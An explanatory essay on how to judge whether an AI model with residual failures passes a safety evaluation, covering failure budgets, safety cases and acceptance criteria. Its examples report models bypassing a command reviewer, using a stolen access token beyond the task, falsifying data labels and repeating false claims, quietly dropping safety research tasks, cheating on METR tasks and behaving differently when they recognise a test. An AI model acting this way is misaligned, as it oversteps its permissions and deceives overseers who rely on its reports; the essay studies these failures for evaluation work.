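# Deciding whether an AI model with minor residual failures passes a safety evaluation

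## What it means to pass a safety evaluation with known failures

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI system to find out how often and how badly it misbehaves. Evaluations of capable systems almost always find some failures, so someone has to decide whether the system can be used despite the failures that remain. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a long account of its remaining failures. Later that month, the company withheld the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a statement by its head of safety systems quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

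Residual failures are failures that remain in the version of a system that a developer submits for approval. Both models had them, so their presence alone cannot explain why OpenAI released one and held back the other.

### From a test result to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes a test of what a model does after one of its commands is blocked. The model is partway through an office task, and a second model that reviews its riskier commands has just blocked one as unsafe. The tested model can give up, look for a safer route, resend nearly the same command, or bypass the reviewer through a gap in its settings. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 5% of runs, overwhelmingly by resending, and exploited the gap in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra did not fail in any run.

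That failure rate depends on how the team chose to define failure. A team that cared only about bypasses would have recorded 0.3% for the older model instead of 5%, from the same transcripts. The choice can matter even more than that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It normally counts a run in which the model cheats as a failure, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, and METR declined to treat any of its estimates as robust.

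Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, the failure rate alone doesn't determine whether a model passes. Suppose an online shop runs an AI refund agent on 3,000 test requests and the agent gets 25 wrong, a rate of 0.83%. To decide whether the agent passes, the shop must also know how many errors it will tolerate and of what kind, and it needs some reason to think that real customers will resemble the test ones. Leaving aside the possibility that the count was low by chance, 25 errors would be acceptable if the shop tolerates one error in 100 requests, but not if it tolerates only one in 200.

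People disagree in this way over real figures. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks drawn from its own employees' work, and in about 0.25% of them the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI commented that "the absolute number remains low". Transformer pointed out that 0.25% is one task in 400, and that the objectionable acts included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. The two differed over how much of this behaviour anyone should accept, and neither disputed the measurement, so more testing of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement.

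*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standardised safety tests and found that 79% of them reduce safety to a proportion of passes and fails, without accounting for how bad each failure is. The paper also objects to the habit of calling this proportion a probability of harm, since it records only how often a model failed on one set of prompts. More broadly, it argues that a safety test is normative because it rests on a view about which outcomes are harmful and how much harm is acceptable. Engineers in older fields state that view openly, as a target for how often a dangerous failure may occur. Readers given only a pass rate have to make that judgement themselves.

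### Three meanings of "minor"

A developer who wants to release a system with residual failures will usually call them minor. "Minor" can mean that a failure has a small effect, that it is rare, or that it occurs only where little is at stake. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the others.

If a tool that writes meeting notes misspells a colleague's name in half of them, the failure is frequent but has a small effect. To show that the effect is small, the developer has to find out who reads the notes, whether anyone copies the name into a contract, and how easily a person can correct it. Tracing a few errors to their consequences may be more useful than thousands of further test runs.

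Suppose a translation app drops the word "not" once in many thousands of sentences. The failure is rare, but in a leaflet about a medicine it could hurt someone. Only many tests on text like the text people really translate can show that it is rare. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives a clear example of failures that are rare but still serious. Working with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI trained its model o3 to withhold or distort relevant information less often. The rate across a range of tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though OpenAI added that "rare but serious failures remained".

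The claim that a failure stays in low-stakes settings is the hardest of the three to support. For example, a chatbot might invent plot details when people ask about films, while its developer maintains that it never invents anything about drug doses. No number of tests on films can support that claim. The developer has to either test the chatbot on high-stakes questions and find that it doesn't invent answers there, or prevent it from answering them.

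All three kinds appear in the results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model in place of the old one, and an automated monitor flagged misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Flags at level 1 or 2, typically for overstating confidence or success, appeared on 13.62% of tasks, so these failures were common but small in effect. The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one per 1,600 tasks. In one of these rare cases, the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read workplace messages, when the user had only asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice.

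The low-stakes claim concerns another test, in which the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-6 Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs, and OpenAI noted that the test covers mainly low-stakes situations. The evidence in the same document is mixed on whether the model also does this when the stakes are higher. OpenAI gave the model unusually hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut beside each one, and the model never attacked the shortcut. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and the results included attacks on outside software projects. The institute saw this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not tell how far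 the model's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had influenced its behaviour, so those 60 runs may overstate the danger. Even so, they mean that any claim that the failures occur only in low-stakes settings needs separate proof.

### A failure as a loss and as evidence

Evaluators can judge a failure as a loss or as evidence, and they need different information for each. The loss depends on how often the failure happens and how much harm it does each time, while its value as evidence depends on what it reveals about the system that produced it.

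The refund agent shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the shop keeps a $4 restocking fee on opened goods, and the agent wrongly refunded it in all 25 failed tests. The loss is $100 over 3,000 requests, or a little over three cents per request, which most shops would accept.

The same 25 errors could have two explanations. In one, a help page still carries last year's rule, and the agent followed it. In the other, the agent was supposed to ask the warehouse whether the goods had been opened, but it sent no query and wrote in the order record that the warehouse had confirmed they were sealed. The loss is $4 per error in both cases, so judged by the loss alone, the agent passes either way. As evidence of how the agent behaves, though, the invented confirmation is alarming, because the same false entry would release the refund on a $900 laptop that never came back. A careful reviewer would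 refuse to pass the agent until somebody had found out when it makes things up.

Conversely, a fault in the payment software could cause a heavy loss by making the agent pay one large refund ten times. Once engineers have repaired the fault and rerun the tests, the failure may be no reason to distrust the agent elsewhere.

When the two readings conflict, it makes sense to deal with the evidence first. The three-cent figure depends on future failures resembling the 25 in the test, and a fabricated record is a reason to doubt that they will.

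Apollo Research faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Seventeen bad labels are a trivial loss, but when testers asked follow-up questions, the model in some cases repeated the false claim to a human or held back a correction, which is different from a slip. The low rate is also hard to interpret. At one high reasoning setting, 41.1% of the model's samples contained remarks showing that it had recognised a test (evaluation awareness), and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that its low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Successful runs, like failures, therefore need to be judged by how much evidence they provide about the model.

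### Why zero failures is the wrong demand

A rule that no system with a known failure can pass is simple but doesn't work as a general standard. For some catastrophic outcomes, though, a single occurrence in testing probably should be enough to fail a system.

A finite test cannot show that the true failure rate is zero. If the refund agent fails on one request in 10,000, it has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an error, in which case the failures would first appear with customers. Tests also cover a limited range of situations. After its model left the planted shortcuts alone in every hacking exercise, OpenAI cautioned that the result did not establish that the model would respect every such boundary in the real world, because the test had covered two planted services in one unusual kind of task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* makes the general point that nobody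 can put a model in every situation it might meet, so all evaluations are proxies.

A model can also avoid failures by doing less. A refund agent that passes every request to a human will never pay out a wrong sum, but it is useless. OpenAI therefore checks whether its models refuse harmless requests as well as how they handle harmful ones. It faced the same problem when deciding on GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the permitted scope and avoiding "laziness", which Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains as stopping short of finishing a task. The withheld model was less lazy than its predecessors but worse at keeping to its limits. Doing less can also be hard to spot. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra dropping parts of safety research tasks without saying so, when it should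 have refused openly, and that the company's engineers suspected its safety training had rewarded this.

The third difficulty is that a zero-failure rule discourages developers from writing harder tests. OpenAI built its current set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models were handling badly, because earlier sets had become too easy to show progress. A set built that way produces failures by design, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A developer who replaced an easy set with one like this would go from passing under a zero-failure rule to failing.

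### Safety cases and acceptance criteria

Neither a failure rate nor the absence of observed failures settles whether a model passes, so the developer has to give reasons. The established format for this is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where it will be used. A safety case consists of objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. In the paper's sketch for an advanced AI system, the objective is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show otherwise. Typically the developer writes the case, a separate reviewer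 looks for flaws in it, and a board or regulator decides. The method spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. Its critics say that it can give false assurance, and the paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for how well it works. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it uses safety cases throughout training and accepts slower releases as a result.

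An acceptance criterion is much smaller. It is a condition, written down before testing, that the results must meet for the system to pass. For the refund agent, it might set the maximum share of requests on which the agent may pay the wrong amount, and specify which requests count and how many the shop will test. The timing matters because almost anyone who has already promised a launch date will find 25 failures tolerable, and a limit of 30 is easy to justify after seeing that count. Such criteria work well for treating failures as losses. They can also treat failures as evidence if the shop specifies in advance that a single false entry in an order record, whatever the sum involved, stops the approval until someone has explained it.

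## Where the limit on failure comes from

Whether the refund agent's 25 errors are acceptable depends on the limit, so somebody has to justify that limit. In a safety case, the justification starts from the broad claim that the system is "safe enough", which Buhl and colleagues use to mean that it does not pose unacceptable risk. No test can measure that directly, but testers can measure how often the system gets something wrong. The developer then needs an argument that connects this error rate to the claim about risk.

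*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out one such argument for a system trained by debate, a method in which AI models argue against each other and a human judges the result. The developer has to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium, a state in which no debater could do better by changing strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases.
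- The error rate will not drift past a limit, written ε, while the system goes on learning in use.
- A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

Machine-learning research can support the claims about training and drift. The claim about outcomes also requires knowing where the system is used, what its mistakes do there, and how much harm people will accept. These facts determine how large ε may be. The claim fails if a single mistake could be disastrous, because any limit above zero permits some mistakes.

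### A failure budget for the refund agent

Safety engineers often derive the limit on failure from a risk tolerance, the amount or chance of harm that the decision-maker has declared acceptable. They divide this tolerance into smaller parts until they reach something they can count in a test.

Suppose the shop's owner wants to limit incidents in which the agent costs a customer more than $1,000. She will accept a 10% chance of such an incident in any year, or roughly one a decade. She can think of two ways it might happen. The agent could reveal a customer's personal details to a fraudster or send a large refund to the wrong account. She allows a 4% yearly chance for each and reserves the remaining 2% for hazards that nobody has thought of.

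The limit also depends on exposure, which is how often the agent meets a situation where it can fail in this way. Of the 100,000 requests the agent handles each year, 20,000 are about an order that someone else placed. Most wrongly revealed details would go to a relative or to a stranger who ignores them, and the shop estimates that one disclosure in 500 would lead to a loss above $1,000. At that rate, 20 disclosures a year would use up the 4% allowance. The limit on the measured failure is therefore 20 disclosures in 20,000 opportunities, or one in 1,000.

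As a formula, the highest tolerable failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{T \times s}{N \times h} = \frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{20{,}000 \times 0.002} = 0.001,$$

where T is the tolerated yearly chance of harm, s is the share given to this hazard, N is the yearly exposure, and h is the chance that one failure leads to harm. The division works because, for rare events, the chance of an incident in a year is almost the same as the expected number of incidents.

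The owner can set the limit on the $4 restocking errors by deciding how much money she is willing to lose to them each year. If she accepts a loss of $4,000 over 100,000 requests, she can afford four cents a request, or one error in every 100 requests. If she accepts only $2,000, the limit is one in 200. The disagreement over the 25 errors is therefore about whether to accept another $2,000 a year in losses.

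Some numbers in the budget are less reliable than others. The tolerance is a decision, so no measurement can correct it. The shop can estimate the exposure from its order records, but this figure changes as the shop grows, and doubling the requests would halve the tolerable rate. The chance that a disclosure leads to harm is the weakest estimate, because the shop rarely learns what strangers do with an address. If the true chance is one in 50 instead of one in 500, the limit tightens to one in 10,000. The calculation also treats disclosures as separate events of similar size. If the agent sent the whole customer list to a fraudster in one message, it could cause as much harm as the budget tolerates over many years.

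For these reasons a careful shop would leave a safety margin between the measured result and the limit, to cover what the test could miss. It might require a measured rate below one in 2,000, which is half the limit. Running more tests reduces the effect of luck on the count, but it doesn't help if the test requests are tidier than real ones or if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. The margin is meant to cover errors of that kind, and its size is a matter of judgement.

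### Probability targets and required rigour

Some older industries set a probability target for each dangerous failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

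IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. The levels use one scale for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, and another for equipment that works continuously.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
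| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

For example, a chemical tank might overflow once in ten years without a shut-off, while the plant's owner tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years. The shut-off has to make overflows 500 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which requires integrity level 2. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the same sequence, in which engineers assess the risk, derive the target level from it, and then decide how to achieve the reduction. They also mention long-standing reservations about integrity levels. One difficulty is that the probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, whereas software fails whenever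 it meets a situation that its designers got wrong. For software, IEC 61508 therefore specifies development methods for each level.

UK safety regulation requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even when a system already meets its numerical limit. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace regulator, sets the limit of tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for the public. Below one in a million, it generally asks for no further reduction. Between those levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If the refund agent reveals details once in 1,500 opportunities, it is within its limit of one in 1,000, but a shop that followed ALARP would still have to improve the identity check if an afternoon's work would halve that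 rate.

DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for software on aircraft, bases its requirements on the harm a failure could do. A team first establishes what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed, then assigns the software one of five levels, from A, where a failure could bring the aircraft down, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At level A the team must meet 71 objectives, and people other than the developers must check many of them. Level D has 26 objectives, and level E has none. The team never assigns the software a probability of failure. Testing could hardly confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion flight-hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

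People disagree about which of these traditions suits a trained model. Level A work depends on tracing code back to written requirements, but nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a model to meet a requirement. A developer could commit to certain training and testing methods instead, but no track record yet links those methods to a known level of reliability. Probability targets look more promising for common, mild failures, because the shop can run thousands of test requests cheaply and the agent fails often enough to estimate a failure rate. However, that rate applies only to the version of the agent and the mix of requests tested.

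Feakins and colleagues think that many quantitative methods from older industries may struggle with systems as uncertain as the most advanced AI models. They also object to relying on tests at release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that crash-free test flights alone would not establish that safety. They see a further problem with multiplying probability by severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite and the product is useless as a guide. They suggest avoiding this problem by using ALARP, under which an operator considers whether further reductions are worth their cost. But the operator still has to estimate the benefit of a further reduction, which is no easier when the severity is infinite.

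Rate limits would make sense where failures are frequent and the damage is bounded, as with the $4 errors. No realistic number of tests could show that a catastrophe nobody has observed has a yearly chance below one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, so most of the evidence about such a catastrophe has to come from how the developer trained, confined and monitored the model.

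### Three baselines

A limit also depends on what the evaluator compares the system with. Suppose a new version of the refund agent reveals personal details once in 800 opportunities. It fails the absolute limit of one in 1,000. But if the human staff who did the job before made the same mistake once in 400, the agent has halved the rate. It therefore passes on marginal risk, which is the risk that a system adds to what would exist without it. If the previous version of the agent failed once in 600, the new one also passes a rule that it must be no worse than the last.

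There is a good case for using marginal risk here because rejecting the agent would send customers back to staff who make the mistake twice as often. The weakness of this approach is that developers can choose the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models, and competitors' models.

Comparison with competitors is especially open to abuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. In the versions examined, both OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it might lower the safeguards it required if another company had already released a dangerous capability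 without equivalent protection, because its own release would then add little risk. Each release may add little risk by itself, but if every developer reasons this way, each relaxation becomes the baseline for the next, and the total risk can rise without any company breaking its own rule.

A developer who compares a model with its predecessor only has to run the same tests on both, without estimating harm. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Such a comparison counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

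Using this baseline repeatedly can let the risk drift upwards. Say the shop starts with a version that reveals details once in 2,000 opportunities, and each update is 10% worse than the last. The shop's tests can't detect a difference that small, so every update passes. After seven updates the rate is one in 1,026, and after the eighth it is one in 933, which is over the absolute limit. A shop that updates its agent every month would exceed the limit within a year. Ziosi and colleagues call the equivalent process across the industry a "boiling frog" dynamic.

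To prevent this, the shop can compare every update with one fixed version as well as with the latest, and keep the absolute limit in force. It should also track how many requests the agent handles, because an agent with a constant failure rate causes twice as many incidents when it serves twice as many customers. If the shop changes its tests, it has to rerun the old version on the new ones, because a harder set, such as OpenAI's difficult conversations, could make a better model look worse.

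Even without drift, the rule is too lenient if the predecessor was poor. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of Apollo Research's 100 runs. A successor that did so in 30 would be an improvement, but still too unreliable to trust with research data.

### What AI organisations publish

Few AI developers have set numerical limits on the behaviour they will accept. xAI, which makes the Grok models, did so in its August 2025 risk management framework. xAI required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help that a model should refuse. It also required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

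These limits have the advantage of being clear enough for an outsider to check, but it is much harder to see why they are the right ones. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI describes the misuse it wants to prevent in terms of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To derive the one-in-20 limit from that description, xAI would need an accepted probability for such an event, an estimate of how many dangerous requests its models receive, and an estimate of how often an answer would lead to an attack, allowing for attackers who can rephrase a refused request. The MASK limit is so loose that a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and pass. The test deliberately applies pressure, so that figure wouldn't be the model's rate of lying in ordinary use, but the limit would still need a justification.

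AILuminate, a test first released in December 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons, gives chatbots one of five grades according to how many of their answers break its safety rules. The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit of fewer than one violation per 1,000 answers. The lower grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system made up of openly available models. A chatbot with between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference gets Good, and one with more than three times as many gets Poor. Because Good means about as safe as the reference, a buyer would need to know how the reference performs before treating that grade as approval.

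The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out a procedure and leaves the limits to the developer. For each large-scale risk, the developer has to define acceptance criteria and explain how it will apply them, with a safety margin. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

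- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to draw out what it can already do.
- Users, attackers or the model itself may get round the safeguards or switch them off.

A developer whose model scores just below a danger level in March should consider whether better tools could push it above that level by June. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often apply thresholds that leave no margin for this.

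Those thresholds are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. A company might decide, for example, that a model able to give substantial help with a biological weapon needs stronger security. Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel with integrity levels. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold mainly reflects whether a harm is possible, and often leaves out the outside conditions that affect how likely it is. So a developer cannot use the threshold to decide how many residual failures to accept once the safeguards are in place.

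OpenAI has recently applied the idea of a safety case to the earlier decision of whether to continue training a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and the model can misbehave during this training long before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices, and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

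OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that, by November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before reaching the public. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. This approach is closer to the aviation software tradition than to a failure budget, because the required protection increases with the potential harm. Much also depends on how the reviewers interpret "sufficient".

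### Missing tolerances and false precision

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. No company documented how it had chosen its tolerance. The researchers argue that outsiders cannot easily tell when a company weakens its standards if it has not stated its tolerance.

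Stelling and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They scored public documents, so a company with strong internal rules but a thin public policy would do badly. They checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. Low scores may also be natural in such a young field. They reported that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but the maximum answer rate of one in 20 in xAI's framework looks like one. Even if they had given xAI credit for it, the broader criticism would stand, because a company can publish a limit without saying how much harm it is meant to allow.

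An outside review of one safety case shows what happens when the limit on failure is missing. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough awareness of its own situation, and it offered test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

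The reviewers wanted to know how strong the evidence needed to be. Safety engineers determine this with a criticality analysis, which considers how severe the harm could be, how exposed people or systems are to it, and how well anyone could control it once it began. The published case had no such analysis and did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, whose products reach billions of people.

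The reviewers judged the case highly critical in their own analysis. A comparable rating for a car or an aircraft would require the most demanding checks, including quantitative risk targets. DeepMind had set no such target, so no one could determine how good the evidence had to be. DeepMind had also listed weaknesses in its own argument and concluded that the case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues found no estimate of the risk those weaknesses left and no reason for accepting it.

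They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was trying to hide anything. A model with permission to change such software could cause similar damage through an ordinary mistake. A safety case that considers only scheming leaves this hazard out of the failure budget.

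The reviewers praised DeepMind's case as unusually explicit about its structure and said that its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. They saw only the public material, and DeepMind may have further analysis that it has not published. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. A research exercise can reasonably leave the tolerance for failure unspecified, but anyone who wanted to rely on this case for a deployment would first have to set one.

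A company with a limit for every risk would still have to combine the risks. Suppose the shop had three teams, each responsible for one hazard, and each team accepted a 10% yearly chance of serious harm. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be 27%, although no team had exceeded its limit. The hazards may also share a cause. For example, an agent that mistakes one customer for another could both reveal an address and misdirect a refund. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies tend to assess risks one at a time in their policies and often don't address the total.

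Older industries have several methods for weighing different risks together, including weighted sums and a rule that accepts one risk if others fall by at least as much. These methods are hard to apply to general-purpose AI, whose possible harms include financial loss, death, discrimination and loss of trust. The shop's owner could divide a single budget because she measured both hazards in the same unit, a customer's loss of more than $1,000. A death and an act of discrimination have no such common unit. Setting separate limits for different kinds of harm avoids having to convert one into another, but someone still has to judge whether the limits are acceptable together.

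Developers have a serious argument against publishing a numerical tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of harm. Some risks, such as losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical record from which to calculate a probability. On this view, a carefully reasoned judgement in words is more honest than an invented figure. The EU Code accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical" as well as numerical ranges.

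The refund budget is open to the same objection. If between one disclosure in 50 and one in 500 leads to serious harm, the limit could be from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and stating only the higher figure would hide that range. The shop might do better with a non-numerical rule requiring the agent to confirm a person's identity before revealing an address. Anyone reading the transcripts could tell whether the agent had broken it.

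The argument against false precision supports rules like that one, but it does not justify promising to keep risk "acceptable" without specifying what that means. Stelling and colleagues criticised such language because it came without measurable conditions, either numerical or verbal. Where a number is possible, publishing the full range also helps show which estimate most needs work. In the shop's case, tracing what happened after past disclosures would narrow the range in a way that another 3,000 test requests could not.

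## Writing acceptance criteria for each task

An acceptance criterion must specify the task, a limit such as one failure in 1,000, how failures are counted, and what happens if the system exceeds the limit. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations in safety-critical industries settle these points for one intended use before they assess the risk. AI developers mostly have to write their own criteria. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, reports that no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI.

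Before anyone sees the test results, the developer first describes the task, then lists what can go wrong, sorts those failures into classes and chooses a rule for each class.

### Describing the task and its failures

The description covers who uses the system, what it has permission to do, and which of its actions someone can undo. Suppose the online shop has grown and wants its refund agent to handle 1,000,000 conversations a year. The agent will look up orders, pay small refunds, and change the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. The old failure budget no longer applies, because the agent now serves more customers and has a more dangerous permission. The shop can correct a wrong refund or write it off. It can fix a wrong bank account only before money reaches that account. If the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the shop cannot undo the disclosure.

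*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a scoring system for AI agents that uses a short file of this kind. The sample file, for an agent that judges creditworthiness, records how independently the agent acts, that it handles personal data, that its actions have real consequences, and that no human oversees it. Bousetouane's company, ProofAgent.ai, develops the system.

The description also has to include the agent's instructions and tools, because they can matter more than the model. Bousetouane ran the same mid-sized model through adversarial tests in healthcare and finance. It failed in 49.79% of turns when it had vague instructions and loosely specified tools, and in 0.54% when it had fuller instructions and stronger safeguards. Every test contained a trap, so neither figure predicts the failure rate in ordinary use. But the gap is wide enough that a developer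 who rewrites an agent's instructions after testing should test the agent again.

The shop can list what might go wrong by going through the agent's permissions one at a time and asking what would happen if the agent used each one for the wrong person, with the wrong amount, or when nobody asked. The list would then include wrongly changed bank details even if no tester had seen the agent make that mistake.

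The list should also separate safety failures from ordinary poor performance. *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in simulation, scores safety and task success separately. A robot can run out of time without doing anything unsafe, or do something dangerous while completing its task.

Next, the developer sorts the failures by their consequences. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four severity levels from an American military standard and attaches a response to each. A failure at the top level halts automated processing, and one at the next level requires a human to review the result before anyone relies on it. Milder failures are left for periodic sampling, and negligible ones need no human attention. Attaching a response to each class helps the developer spot redundant classes, since two that lead to the same response could be merged. The refund agent's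 failures fall into three classes: minor, serious and critical.

### One failure rate in three tasks

Suppose three systems each make a bad mistake in one task out of 200. One drafts emails, and its typical mistake is a wrong date. The user reads each draft before sending it and can correct the date in seconds, so a company might accept this rate or even a higher one.

Another system advises hospital doctors on drug doses. If it makes 100 suggestions a day, the hospital will receive a dangerous one every other day on average. Doctors will catch some of them, but they may check less carefully after weeks of good advice. The hospital would need a far lower limit for dangerous doses, but it could tolerate clumsy explanations as often as the email writer does.

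The last system is a coding agent with production access, which means it can change the live system customers depend on. If its mistake is to delete live data, a team that gives it 50 tasks a day can expect a deletion about every four days, with nobody reading the command first. The same agent with the same failure rate might pass if it worked on a copy of the system and a programmer approved its changes, because the team could replace a deleted copy in a few minutes.

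Even within one task, a failure rate alone can mislead. *When and How Severely* (2026) disturbed the inputs of AI driving models and recorded when they failed and how badly. The models failed at lane keeping under milder disturbance than at responding to stop signals, but only 2.9% of the lane-keeping failures were highly severe, compared with 11.8% of the stop-signal failures. A criterion based only on how easily the model fails would have treated lane keeping as the greater danger.

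The acceptable failure rate also depends on the conditions of the test. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) suggests that an agency might accept some failures in a model that testers have given a harmful goal and pushed to pursue it, but find the same rate unacceptable in a model that developed the goal through its own training. The paper also allows for an acceptable rate of 0% in some settings. Under that criterion, one observed failure is enough to reject the system.

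### Choosing a rule for each class

A developer can respond to a class of failure in three ways. A hard block fails the system on a single breach, whatever its other scores, which suits failures too damaging or alarming to allow even once. A capped rate allows failures up to a set limit, which suits those the organisation can tolerate in small numbers. Failures that would never delay a release, such as a stiff greeting, only need to be reported.

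The shop sets these criteria for the refund agent:

| Failure class | Failure | Loss per failure | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong small refund | $20 | Observed in no more than 1% of trials |
| Serious | Another customer's data revealed | $5,000 | True rate below 1 in 2,000, at 95% confidence |
| Critical | Customer's bank details wrongly changed | $50,000 | True rate below 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, and any observed case is a hard block |

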